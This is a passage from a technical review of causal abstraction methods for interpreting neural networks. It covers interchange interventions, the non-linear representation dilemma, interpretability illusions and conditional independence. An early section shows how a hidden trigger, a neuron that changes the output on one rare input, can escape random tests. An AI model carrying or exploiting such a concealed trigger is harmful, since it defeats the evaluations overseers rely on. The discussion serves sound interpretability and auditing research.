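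The new measure also needs explicit translations between low-level and high-level values, and Méloux and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. Interchange interventions don't need these translations, so IIA remains easier to use on language models.

### Rare triggers

Méloux and colleagues also measured how many tests it takes to find a rare error. They compiled transformers that rank the numbers in a list, and paired them with a description that is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, which happens one time in ten for a list of ten numbers. The number of tests needed grew in proportion to the length of the list, and so to the rarity of the error, but did not depend on the size of the network.

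To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs on one input in a thousand, an experimenter needs about 3,000 random tests. For an error on one input in a million, the experimenter needs about three million. In general, the number of tests needed to find a rare error is about three divided by the fraction of inputs on which it occurs.

Suppose someone gives the three-number adder an extra neuron that turns on only for the input 7, 7, 7 and then forces the output to 0. If the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, this is one of a thousand possible inputs. Swaps of S₁ fail only when 7, 7, 7 is the base, so IIA over all pairs is 99.9%, and the hidden behavior accounts for all of the missing 0.1%. An experimenter who tried 512 random pairs would have about a 60% chance of seeing no failures.

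Many of these experiments test only inputs that the network answers correctly, which makes the problem worse. Li and colleagues reasonably do this to separate failures of the explanation from failures at the task. But the adder gets 7, 7, 7 wrong, so the restriction removes that input and IIA rises to 100%. Concentrating the tests on suspicious inputs can help, but only if the experimenter has some idea of what the trigger looks like.

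### When two inputs always agree

A description can pass on every permitted input and still identify the wrong cause. A critic of causal abstraction showed this with a five-variable model. The model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂, but only X₁ affects the output. X₃ copies X₁, and the output, X₅, copies X₃. X₄ has no effect on the output. The only permitted inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal.

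The proposed description is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before. We correctly align Y₂ with X₃ and Y₃ with X₅, but we align Y₁ with X₂, the input that has no effect. We test this alignment by running both models normally and by setting X₃ and Y₂ to the same value. The table shows some of these tests, followed by an input that isn't permitted.

| Inputs X₁, X₂ | Intervention | Network, translated to Y₁, Y₂, Y₃ | Chain |
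|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0 | set X₃ to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| 1, 1 | set X₃ to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 (not permitted) | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

The chain passes every permitted test but fails when the two inputs differ. We could restrict the description to cases where X₁ equals X₂. Its predictions would then be correct, but it would still attribute the output to X₂, which plays no part in producing it.

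The puzzle depends on ruling out interventions on the inputs. If we may overwrite X₂ alone, the chain fails. With both inputs at 0, setting X₂ to 1 leaves the network's output at 0, but the chain predicts 1. This test is obvious in a model with five labeled variables, but less so when two concepts always occur together in the data and nobody has thought to separate them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together, so a method that learns concepts from them can't tell the two apart.

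Another reply to the puzzle was that no set of tests can guarantee anything about new inputs without further assumptions. For any description that passes, we can construct another network that behaves the same on every tested input but differently on one more. The critic accepted this but still thought the chain was a bad explanation even of the two permitted inputs.

### Does the description hold for new inputs?

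Joshi and colleagues describe a similar limit on what experiments on language models can show. If changing the activations in some layer makes a model refuse more requests, the result supports a claim about the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the layer contains the only mechanism for refusal, or that the same change would work against new prompts written to get around it. Further experiments are needed to find out whether a finding extends to other inputs, and those have had mixed results.

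Some circuits do work on inputs unlike the ones used to find them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* studied how models continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers built prompts from words of different frequencies and extracted 75 circuits from five models. Circuits found with common and rare words had different connections, but they worked across all the frequency ranges. A core shared by the circuits from most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. This is good evidence that the mechanism doesn't depend on word frequency, though every prompt used the same task.

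Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the experimenters preserved every outgoing connection of each selected component, instead of only the connections in the circuit. A circuit that seems to generalize under this looser test may be relying on connections outside the circuit.

Other circuits carry over less well. The "Mary and John" circuit can fail systematically on some harmless inputs, according to earlier work cited in the same paper. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that circuits from standard methods fail to generalize beyond the kind of data used to find them. Circuits selected for stability did better in both image networks and GPT-2.

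*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. It examines whether a small model that fits a network on familiar inputs can help predict when the network will answer unfamiliar ones correctly. Its main method copies the activations for a high-level variable from a new question into several questions that the network already answers correctly. If the outputs change as the small model predicts, the network has probably computed the variable in the usual way, so the method predicts that the network's answer to the new question is correct.

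The test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and changes that shouldn't affect the task, such as a different currency in the price questions. The score in the table is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. The last column shows the score for a probe trained on activations at the end of the prompt.

| Task and change | Llama's accuracy before and after | Swapping the variable | Llama's confidence (best version) | Probe |
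|---|---|---|---|---|
| prices, different currency | 96%, 91% | 0.856 | 0.631 | 0.627 |
| "Mary and John", different language | 98%, 83% | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.607 |
| facts about entities, different examples in the prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.931 | 0.739 | 0.858 |
| multiple choice, added distraction | 65%, 55% | 0.810 | 0.770 | 0.694 |

The swapping method did best on eight of the ten changes that Huang and colleagues tried. The probe failed on prices even though it had scored 0.955 on the familiar questions. A quantity that merely accompanies correct answers can stop doing so when the inputs change, but the network's answer still depends on the variables it uses.

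The advantage was smallest on the multiple-choice questions, which cover many subjects and for which the small model describes only part of what Llama does. On the familiar version of that task, Llama's confidence predicted correct answers slightly better than swapping did. Some variables in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly whether answers to unfamiliar questions would be correct. Huang and colleagues think the network computes these variables easily whether or not its answer is correct, so a mistake must arise later.

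The method also has to run the network on each new question before it can make a prediction. It can indicate that the small model probably doesn't apply to an input, but it doesn't let us identify those inputs from the small model alone.

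## Can any algorithm be fitted to any network?

To find a variable that is spread across many neurons, experimenters have to choose which alignment maps to search. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but the theory of causal abstraction only requires an alignment map to be invertible, so that it loses no information. Most invertible functions are far more complicated than a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task perfectly. An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% would then be no evidence of which algorithm the network uses.

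### Making an adder multiply

The three-number adder shows how the proof works. Its hidden neurons compute *z*, *x* + *z* and 2*x* + 2*y*, and its output is the first plus half the third. Suppose the inputs are digits from 0 to 9, and consider an absurd algorithm that computes the product P = *xy* and then outputs *x* + *y* + *z* + P − *xy*. In an ordinary run the last two terms cancel, so the answer is correct. But if we run the algorithm on 1, 3, 5 and set P to 20, its value for the input 4, 5, 6, the output is 9 + 20 − 3 = 26.

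The adder never multiplies anything, yet we can build a map that makes it pass every test of this algorithm:

1. Give each input a code by writing its digits together, such as 135 for 1, 3, 5. The hidden activations determine the input, so they also determine the code.
2. Let the map turn the activations for each input into three new coordinates, all equal to the code. The input 1, 3, 5 becomes (135, 135, 135).
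3. Align P with the first coordinate, and translate 135 as 1 × 3 = 3. The other two coordinates are spare.
4. Perform the swap. Copying the first coordinate from the run on 4, 5, 6 gives (456, 135, 135). No input produces this mixture, so we can still choose which activations it stands for. It also identifies both inputs, so we can work out that the algorithm's answer is 26.
5. Let the mixture stand for activations that no input produces and that make the adder output 26. For example, (0.5, 456135, 51) works because 0.5 + 51/2 = 26. The adder ignores its second neuron, so that neuron can hold a different number for each mixture.

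The same rule covers all 999,000 such mixtures, and we can then extend the map to the remaining activations in any invertible way. The adder now passes all one million swaps, but the multiplication takes place in the map, because we had to compute the algorithm's answer ourselves to decide where the map should send each mixture.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and the spare coordinates carry a record of the earlier variables. It covers interchange interventions on any number of variables, but not interventions that set activations to arbitrary values. It needs five assumptions:

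| Assumption | Why the proof needs it | How realistic it is |
|---|---|---|
| someone could number all the inputs in a list | there are always enough unused activations for the mixtures | true of texts and digital images |
| different inputs produce different activations in every layer | the activations determine the code | proved for transformers with random weights, with probability 1 |
| every output is reachable from every layer | some activations give the required answer | usually true of language models |
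| the network has enough layers and neurons, with one to spare in each layer | each variable gets its own coordinate | likely for large networks |
| the network solves the task | the map can't change the output of a run without swaps | common in studies of this kind |

The adder whose hidden neurons compute *x* and *y* + *z* shows why different inputs must produce different activations. Its activations are 1 and 8 on both 1, 3, 5 and 1, 2, 6. If P is set to 20, the algorithm outputs 26 for the first input and 27 for the second. The network can't give different outputs for the two inputs because its output neuron receives the same activations for both, so no map can make it pass.

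So even if any map is allowed, an algorithm can't be fitted to a network that has discarded information the algorithm needs. But networks may discard very little. Sutter and colleagues ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network, repeated this with ten random seeds, and never found two inputs that produced the same activations.

### Untrained networks that pass

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that training can find it. To test this, Sutter and colleagues compared rotations with reversible neural networks, which transform activations non-linearly and can be run backward. One test used the puzzle in which a network decides whether two pairs of objects are both matching or both different. With a rotation, IIA for the two matches fell substantially in the network's third layer. With a reversible network, it was close to perfect in all three layers. Even when the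 puzzle network had random weights, the most complex map reached over 80% IIA in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

Their most informative experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. Let *a*, *b* and *c* represent whether each of three pairs of objects matches. The formulas "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)" and "*b* and (*a* or *c*)" always give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. The researchers used interchange intervention training to build one set of steps into a network, then tested the network for both sets.

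| Steps built into the network | Those steps, with a rotation | The other steps, with a rotation | Either set, with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "*a* and *b*", "*b* and *c*" | about 100% | about 75% | close to 100% |
| "*b*", "*a* or *c*" | about 100% | about 65% | 100% |

Rotations identified the right algorithm in both cases, whereas non-linear maps could hardly tell the two apart.

The researchers then tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters on the "Mary and John" sentences, where the model has to supply the name that appears only once. The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights at every size, although these models can't do the task. The two smallest models can't do it even after training.

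This seems to go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But in the construction, the network's own answer matters only when the base and the source are the same input. In any other swap, the mixture of the two is new, so the map can supply the answer.

As the model got better at the task, simpler maps could reach a high IIA. The largest model began to solve the task after about 3,000 training steps. When the map was a reversible network with eight layers, IIA was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. With four layers, it dipped at step 1,000. With one or two layers, it reached 100% only later in training, and when the map was a rotation, it came close to 100% only at the end.

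Not every search succeeded. For the puzzle, IIA for the variable "which object comes first" stayed near 50% with all the maps. A reversible network could memorize 1,000 training pairs with an IIA above 99%, but its IIA didn't exceed 55% on 1.28 million pairs. The puzzle network still contained the information, but in a form that was hard to extract. In its third layer, the smallest distance between activations was about 45 times as large for inputs that differed in which pairs matched as for inputs that agreed on this.

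Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Experimenters who allow only linear maps assume that networks store variables linearly, and may miss variables stored in other ways. If they allow any map, almost every algorithm fits, and there is no accepted principle for choosing a restriction in between.

Some networks store variables non-linearly. In their work on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues describe small networks that learned to repeat sequences of symbols. These networks store a symbol's identity in the direction of an activation vector and its position in the vector's magnitude. However, Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly.

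### Several explanations for one network

Even if researchers agreed on which maps to allow, more than one explanation could fit the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same network's behavior, and several interpretations of a single circuit. They also found that several algorithms aligned with the same network, and that one algorithm aligned with different parts of it.

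Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Suppose a neuron is on only when *p* and *q* are both true. We can say it computes "*p* and *q*", or let "off" stand for true and say it computes "*p* is false or *q* is false". The two descriptions make the same predictions and differ only in labeling. The ambiguity matters more when the algorithms have different steps. An engineer who wants a network to ignore *b* in the formulas above could change one variable if the network computes "*b* and (*a* or *c*)", but would have to change two if it computes "(*a* and *b*) or (*b* and *c*)".

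In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) respond by asking whether two networks use the same algorithm, without trying to identify it. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't contribute to the behavior, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. They then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if there is no difference and 0 if the two networks are always distinguishable.

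They tested this on six hand-designed algorithms for deciding whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once, with 100 networks for each algorithm. Scores were high between networks with the same algorithm. The average score was 0.43 between the four algorithms that sort the list, and 0.01 between those and the two that count. On the "Mary and John" task, the average was 0.73 within the Pythia family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two, in line with earlier findings that the families use different circuits.

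The method could save work if a small network used the same algorithm as a large one. But it doesn't avoid the dilemma, because it measures how well a linear function converts one network's activations into the other's. Two networks that carry out the same steps could look different if their activations are related non-linearly.

### Swaps through dormant pathways

Restricting the search to linear maps rules out the construction in the theorem, but a linear map can still produce misleading results. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a network of three hidden neurons. The first copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is connected to the output but is 0 for every input. The third copies the input and passes it to the output. The output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the network returns its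 input.

With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). We now swap along the direction that combines the first two neurons equally. The first neuron differs by 4 between the runs and the second doesn't differ, so the swap raises each by 2 and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if we had copied the third neuron. The direction seems to hold the input and control the output, but neither neuron contributes to the output in an ordinary run, because the output doesn't depend on the first and the second is normally 0. The swap changes the output by using the first neuron's value to activate the second.

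One of the paper's checks removes the part of the direction that the rest of the network doesn't use, then repeats the swap. If the effect remains, that is evidence against an illusion. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, whose value is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Another check compares how much the inputs vary along the two parts of the direction.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in a language model doing the "Mary and John" task. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits their figures. Swapping along one direction in a block of neurons reduced the margin for the right name by 46.7%, while swapping the block's whole activations increased it by 8%. Such a gap is reason to suspect an illusion but doesn't prove one, since a direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine also had a larger effect than the whole block. Looking for unusually large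 changes wouldn't help either, because the change along a single direction is never larger than the difference between the two runs. A swap can therefore open a dormant pathway without an extreme edit.

Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger (also an author of the original paper) and colleagues replied in 2024. According to Sutter and colleagues in *Parasite Features*, Wu and colleagues argue that an intervention isn't inherently wrong because it uses activations the network doesn't read, and that whether these cases are illusions depends on the definition of causality.

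The reply is right that unread activations are not a problem in themselves, since the adder's description stayed correct when the group aligned with S₁ included a neuron that nothing reads. Including the dormant neuron is harder to defend because, as with steering, the combined direction reliably controls the output but misrepresents how the network normally produces it.

*Parasite Features* describes a related problem that doesn't need a dormant pathway. Suppose a language model correctly chooses "is" after a singular noun and "are" after a plural one, and also has a neuron that records the noun's gender but that nothing reads. Consider a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls the verb. Swapping the value along that direction from "the woman" into "the man next to the counter" can change "is" to "are", as if the model made verbs agree with gender. The model uses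 the verb direction all the time, so a check for dormancy would not catch this.

Checking ordinary runs would catch this example, because the model completes "the woman next to the counter" with "is", while the imagined rule requires "are". A score based only on swaps that should change the verb would miss it. The paper also reports that distributed alignment search found such features in trained models, not just invented ones, on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

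### The rock that runs every program

Philosophers have faced a version of this problem. If a physical system runs a program whenever we can match its states to the program's states, then a rock runs every program. Suppose a program passes through state A, then B, then A again. The atoms in a rock are always moving, so the rock passes through three different physical states. If we call the first and third "A" and the second "B", the rock counts as having run the program. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 made well-known arguments of this kind, now called triviality arguments.

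David Chalmers answered that a system runs a program only if it would still have followed the program had its state been different, so one matching sequence of states is not enough. He also required the program's state to have several components, each realized in the system, with the right causal relations between them. Our labels for the rock meet neither condition.

Causal abstraction includes both conditions, since interventions test what would happen if one variable were different while the others stayed the same. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than the earlier ones. It shows that if a network solves a task and keeps different inputs distinct, we can recode its activations so that it meets the causal conditions for every algorithm for that task. These restrictions still make the conclusion narrower than the one about rocks.

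Geiger and colleagues accept that a network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map provides real control over the network. For example, anyone who has the map for the product algorithm can set P to 20 and get 26 from the adder. But Geiger and colleagues say a claim that a network implements an algorithm can be true without being a good explanation, which leaves open what else an explanation has to do.

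### Narrowing the choice of maps

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps, and the test then still serves much of its purpose. In the networks with known algorithms, rotations identified the correct algorithm, and on the "Mary and John" task their scores roughly followed the model's own accuracy during training. However, the restriction makes a low score ambiguous, since the variable may be absent or stored non-linearly. Later layers can easily read linearly stored information, which partly justifies the restriction. But dormant pathways and parasite features show that even a linear map can link parts of a network that don't normally work together.

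One could instead allow any map but penalize complex ones. The Pythia results suggest that complexity is informative, since simpler maps worked only once the model had learned the task. A penalty would also favor the right hypothesis in the adder, because the alignment for S₁ only halves one activation, while the map for P has to multiply. However, the rule for P is also quite short, so a small penalty might not rule it out.

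It isn't clear how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers had the same argument about probes, because a complex probe can learn to compute a quantity the network doesn't use. Proposals included measuring how well a probe could memorize arbitrary labels and preferring the probe with the shortest description, but none settled the argument.

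A third remedy is to require the map to work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the largest Pythia model with random weights, which couldn't do the task. On the trained version, the map still reached perfect IIA, and a rotation did reasonably well.

Requiring the map to generalize rules out memorized tables, but it is less effective at choosing between algorithms. In the networks with known algorithms, the wrong algorithm also scored close to 100% on pairs that weren't used to train the map. The map for the product algorithm is also a general rule, so it works for every digit. A map that has learned to carry out the algorithm itself can therefore pass.

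Geiger and colleagues propose a more demanding version. If a child solves the matching puzzle with shapes and faces by checking each pair, we expect the child to solve it with arrows too. Similarly, a good description of a network should help predict what the network does with new kinds of input, and perhaps after further training. They argue that a description is unlikely to do this if its variables don't reflect how the network works. Llama's results on price questions in a different currency support this argument, at least for variables found with linear maps.

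They also say that multi-layer reversible networks couldn't learn the maps in the theorem. That is consistent with the results for the variable "which object comes first", but not with the results for the random language models, on which such maps scored 100%. Their proposal assumes that we can tell which new inputs belong to the same task, although they acknowledge that tasks often have vague boundaries.

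Two other safeguards also fail to rule out the construction used in the theorem. Méloux and colleagues concede that a sufficiently contrived translation could pass their causal abstraction error test. They list several partial protections, including giving each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables and intervening on several variables at once. The theorem's construction already meets the first condition, and it still works under simultaneous interventions.

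The remaining idea is to count a variable only if the network uses it to represent something. Geiger and colleagues give three conditions: the variable must carry information about a property, the system must use that information in the task, and the variable must be able to misrepresent the property. One of their own examples shows that these conditions exclude little, although they seem to rule out arbitrary labels.

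The example circuit solves the matching puzzle with two intermediate variables. D₁ records whether the first pair matches. D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output copies D₂, and the circuit never uses D₁. A new variable, B₂, is defined as true when D₁ and D₂ agree and false otherwise. If the first pair matches, the answer is "true" exactly when the second pair matches, and if the first pair doesn't match, the answer is "false" exactly when the second pair matches. B₂ is therefore true exactly when the second pair matches.

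D₁ and B₂ together contain the same information as D₁ and D₂, so the recoding is invertible. In the new variables, the circuit checks each pair and then compares the results. To change only the first pair's result, an experimenter has to override D₁ and rewire D₂ at the same time. Geiger and colleagues judge that all three conditions hold here, though many people would deny that the circuit works this way. They conclude that representations defined purely by their causal role don't solve the problem either, and that the maps worth allowing may differ between brains and artificial networks, and from one set of tasks to another.

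## Do conditional independencies survive?

A network and its small model can match under intervention without sharing the same conditional independencies. Two variables are independent if knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other, and conditionally independent if this holds once we know a third. The network can have independencies that the small model lacks, and vice versa. In the diagram of the adder's small model, no arrow runs from *z* to S₁, but we can't conclude from this alone that knowing *z* tells us nothing about S₁.

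### What a causal graph implies

A causal graph has an arrow into each variable from every variable that its mechanism uses. Schooltink and Zennaro (2024), in *Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions*, give an example in which smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits in the lungs, and the tar causes lung cancer and shortness of breath. We can work out several relations from the arrows alone:

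- Smokers get cancer more often. But smoking acts only through tar, so among people with the same amount of tar, smoking tells us nothing more about cancer.
- Cancer and shortness of breath tend to occur together because tar causes both. Among people with the same amount of tar, they are independent.
- Smoking and pollution are independent in the whole population. Among people with a lot of tar, they are not, because someone who never smoked has probably breathed polluted air.

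The general test, d-separation, checks whether every path between two variables is blocked. Knowing the middle variable of a chain, or a common cause, blocks the path through it. A common effect blocks the path through it unless that effect, or something it causes, is known. If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent given what is known, however strong or weak the individual causes are. An open path implies dependence only under a further assumption, called faithfulness, which fails when influences along different paths cancel exactly.

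A trained network has no randomness of its own, so two activations can be independent only relative to a distribution of inputs. If we draw the adder's three digits independently, S₁ and *w* are independent. If we keep the same weights but take the inputs from a list in which *z* always equals *x*, S₁ and *w* are dependent, since a *w* of 9 means S₁ is at least 9.

The words in a real text depend on each other in many ways, so most pairs of activations in a language model are probably at least slightly correlated when we don't condition on anything. If we condition on every activation in a layer that all information has to pass through, everything later in the network is determined, so later activations are trivially independent of everything else. The informative claims are about cases where we condition on a few variables and the rest still vary.

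### Summaries can destroy an independence

Let A and N be two fair coins. Suppose B records both results, and C copies A's result from B. Given B, A and C are independent, because B determines both. Now suppose a high-level model summarizes B by N alone. Given N, we can guess C correctly only half the time, but if we also see A, we know C. A high-level chain from A through N to C would imply that A and C are independent given N, but they are perfectly correlated.

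The damage comes from summarizing B, the variable we condition on. Summarizing A and C would have been harmless, since any function of A is independent of any function of C whenever A and C are independent, and the same is true given B. (This assumes that the two summaries don't share a variable.)

In Xia and Bareinboim's insurance example, conditional independence is partly lost. If we know the exact plan, also knowing the company doesn't change the chance that a claim will succeed. But if we know only that the plan is cheap, the chance is 74% at the company that mostly offers the better cheap plan and 26% at the one that mostly offers the worse one.

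In both examples the summary merges values that have different effects. If the summary of B merges only values that have the same effect on C, the independence in such a chain survives. The summary then keeps everything about B that affects C, so once the summary is known, A provides no further information about C.

### From the small model back to the network

Variables that are independent in the high-level model may be represented by dependent neurons in the network, even when the abstraction is exact. In the version of the adder where the two neurons for S₁ include a spare copy of *z*, S₁ and *w* are independent if we draw the inputs independently, but the groups of neurons that represent them are not, because both groups contain *z*.

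Wentworth identified a condition under which independence between high-level variables implies independence between the low-level variables they summarize. Let L₁ and L₂ be two groups of low-level variables that are far apart, and let H₁ and H₂ be their summaries. The condition is that once we know H₁, learning about L₂ gives us no more information about L₁, and likewise with the groups swapped. In an example from *public static what is abstraction*, someone types 3 + 4 into a calculator. The exact voltages in the circuit affect only things within a few microns, except through the result, 7, which affects the wider world when someone reads it.

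In symbols, the condition is:

P(L₁, L₂, H₁, H₂) = P(H₁, H₂) · P(L₁ | H₁) · P(L₂ | H₂)

All the dependence between the groups is in the first factor. If the summaries are independent, that factor is P(H₁) · P(H₂), and the right side is a product of one part for each group. Summing over the summaries gives P(L₁, L₂) = P(L₁) · P(L₂), so the groups are also independent.

The argument for conditional independence adds a third distant group, L₃, with summary H₃:

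1. The condition now gives P(H₁, H₂, H₃) · P(L₁ | H₁) · P(L₂ | H₂) · P(L₃ | H₃) for all the variables together.
2. If H₁ and H₂ are independent given H₃, the first factor becomes P(H₁ | H₃) · P(H₂ | H₃) · P(H₃).
3. Summing over H₁ and H₂ leaves P(L₁ | H₃) · P(L₂ | H₃) · P(L₃, H₃), so L₁ and L₂ are independent given H₃.
4. L₃ determines H₃ and has nothing further to tell us about L₁ or L₂. They are therefore also independent given L₃.

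Interventions work similarly. Suppose an experimenter sets L₂ to some value *v*, which translates to *f*(*v*), and this affects L₁ only through the summaries. Writing "do" for an intervention, we get:

P(L₁ | do(L₂ = *v*)) = P(H₁ | do(H₂ = *f*(*v*))) · P(L₁ | H₁)

The last factor doesn't depend on *v*, so changing *v* changes the distribution of the distant group exactly when it changes the distribution of that group's summary. Therefore, if a causal graph correctly describes the summaries with and without intervention, it also correctly describes the groups.

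The result covers only distant groups and graphs without loops. A system with feedback has to be unrolled over time, and Wentworth did not work through that case. The result also does not show that the high-level graph is the only one that fits the low-level variables. Many examples of the concepts people use seem to meet the condition, but he left open why they should.

For neural networks, the main difficulty is the condition. The adder with the spare copy fails it, because *w* reveals the copy of *z* in the other group and S₁ doesn't. Neurons in the same layer often receive the same inputs, so it isn't clear which groups count as far apart. Checking the condition for a particular pair of groups would require examining the low-level dependencies that we hoped to infer from the small model.

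### Which arrows the small graph needs

We can also start from the low-level graph and ask which arrows a simpler graph must have. *Causal Effect Identification in Cluster DAGs* (Anand, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) divides the variables into clusters. It draws an arrow from one cluster to another if any variable in the first directly causes any variable in the second. If variables in two clusters share an unobserved cause, it draws a double-headed arrow between the clusters.

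When d-separation shows two clusters to be independent, they are provably independent in every low-level graph that fits the clustered one. An open path is less informative, because the clusters it connects may still be independent. Suppose A causes B₁ and B₂ causes C, but B₁ and B₂ are unrelated. Putting B₁ and B₂ in one cluster B creates the chain A → B → C, even though A has no influence on C.

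Clustering can also create loops. In a medical example from Anand and colleagues, the blood pressure drug lisinopril affects sleep, blood pressure affects a patient's other illnesses, and medication history affects who gets the drug. Grouping sleep with blood pressure, and medication history with the other illnesses, makes the arrows form a loop. Anand and colleagues exclude such groupings because the standard test needs a graph without loops.

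Yvernes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Relaxing partition admissibility in Cluster-DAGs*, allow loops in the clustered graph. They consider all the loop-free low-level graphs that could produce it, and accept an independence only if it holds in every one. When their test rejects an independence, they can construct a low-level graph in which that independence fails. Allowing loops could be useful for neural networks, where a group that spans several layers can easily create one.

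A simpler graph may also leave variables out. If we drop tar from the smoking example, each cause needs an arrow to each illness. With only those arrows, the graph would imply that cancer and shortness of breath are independent given smoking and pollution, so Schooltink and Zennaro add a double-headed arrow between the illnesses to represent their shared cause, tar. Alternatively, we could cluster tar with one of the other variables, but clustering it with smoking prevents us from intervening on smoking separately, and clustering it with cancer makes cancer seem to cause shortness of breath.

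When the summary of a variable M merges values that have different effects, the graph needs further arrows. Xia and Bareinboim give three rules for adding them. In the table, E is an effect of M, P is any other variable, and ↔ stands for an unobserved common cause.

| Arrows in the clustered graph | Arrows to add | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P → M → E | P → E | P carries information about the lost details of M |
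| P ↔ M → E | P ↔ E and M ↔ E | the unobserved cause also influences the lost details |
| P ← M → E | P ↔ E | P and E both depend on the lost details |

The first rule adds an arrow from the insurance company to the success of the claim, and from A to C in the coin example. Xia and Bareinboim prove that the resulting graph has exactly the arrows it needs. A description that discards more may therefore need more arrows, and one with very coarse variables may need arrows between almost all of them.

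### Where a sparse diagram comes from

Definitions of causal abstraction mostly concern values rather than arrows. Zennaro notes in his review that Rischel's definition places no constraint on arrows, whereas Otsuka and Saigo's doesn't allow a description to drop or reverse them arbitrarily. Schooltink and Zennaro connect the two approaches by considering abstractions that match under intervention and whose value maps are one-to-one, so that grouping variables loses no values. Assuming faithfulness, they prove that the high-level graph of such an abstraction must be the clustered graph, with the extra arrows described above if the abstraction drops variables. Conversely, every clustered graph has a matching abstraction of this kind.

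They also show what changes when several low-level values share a high-level value. Different high-level distributions must come from different low-level ones, but equal high-level distributions can also come from different low-level ones. Since independence means that certain distributions are equal, a dependence in the high-level model always holds in the network, but variables that are independent in the high-level model may be dependent in the network.

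Every neuron in a neural network layer typically connects to every neuron in the next, so the clustered graph has nearly every possible arrow. If a small model matches the network but has few arrows, these results imply that the missing ones must be due to merged values or to influences that cancel. Merging values makes an explanation simpler, but it also prevents us from inferring that an independence in the small model holds in the network.

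Cancellation causes a different problem. *Learning Causal Abstractions of Linear Structural Causal Models* (Massidda, Magliacane and Bacciu, 2024) studies linear models with linear summaries. If nothing cancels, the small model has an arrow from one variable to another exactly when every low-level variable used in the first summary influences at least one used in the second, either directly or through variables that no summary uses. The paper also gives an example in which one variable influences another along routes that cancel. The small model correctly has no arrow between the two, although the low-level graph has a path. Its predictions hold only if nobody interferes with one of the routes, for example by ablating a neuron that the small model leaves out.

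### Both levels in one model

So far we have compared two separate graphs. If we put the network and its summary in one graph, we can't use d-separation to read off how they relate, because a summary is a function of the variables it summarizes.

*Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a list of numbers, its mean, and a noisy copy of the mean. Suppose the numbers are three dice rolls. Once we know the mean, learning the individual rolls doesn't help us predict the copy. Learning the mean doesn't help either if we already know the rolls, because we can calculate it from them. Yet the copy depends on the rolls and the mean. No graph can represent all three facts through d-separation, because any graph that implies the two conditional independencies also implies that the copy is independent of the rolls and the mean together. According to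 the paper, an older extension of d-separation for deterministic variables doesn't solve this case.

They replace the graph with a list of independent sources of randomness, here the three dice and the noise. Every other variable, at any level, is a function of these sources. The history of a variable is the smallest set of sources that determines it. If we learn a fact, the history must also include any source that the fact ties to those already in it. For example, if we learn that two coins landed the same way up, the history of the first coin then includes both coins. Two variables are structurally independent given a third if, for every value of the third, their histories share no source.

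This gives the right answers for the dice and for the coins A and N:

| Variables | What we know | Their histories | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the mean, the noisy copy | the dice | nothing; the noise | independent |
| the dice, the noisy copy | the mean | the dice; the noise | independent |
| A, C | both coins | nothing; nothing | independent |
| A, C | N | A; A | dependent |

In the adder, the sources are *x*, *y* and *z*. The history of S₁ is *x* and *y*, and the history of *w* is *z*, so S₁ and *w* are independent. In the same model, the two neurons that S₁ summarizes have all three inputs in their history, so they are not independent of *w*.

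Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are independent for every choice of probabilities for the sources. This excludes coincidences. If we toss two fair coins and record whether the results differ, that record is independent of the first coin. But if the second coin lands heads 51% of the time, the independence disappears. (They bias the first coin instead, but that alone would leave the two independent.)

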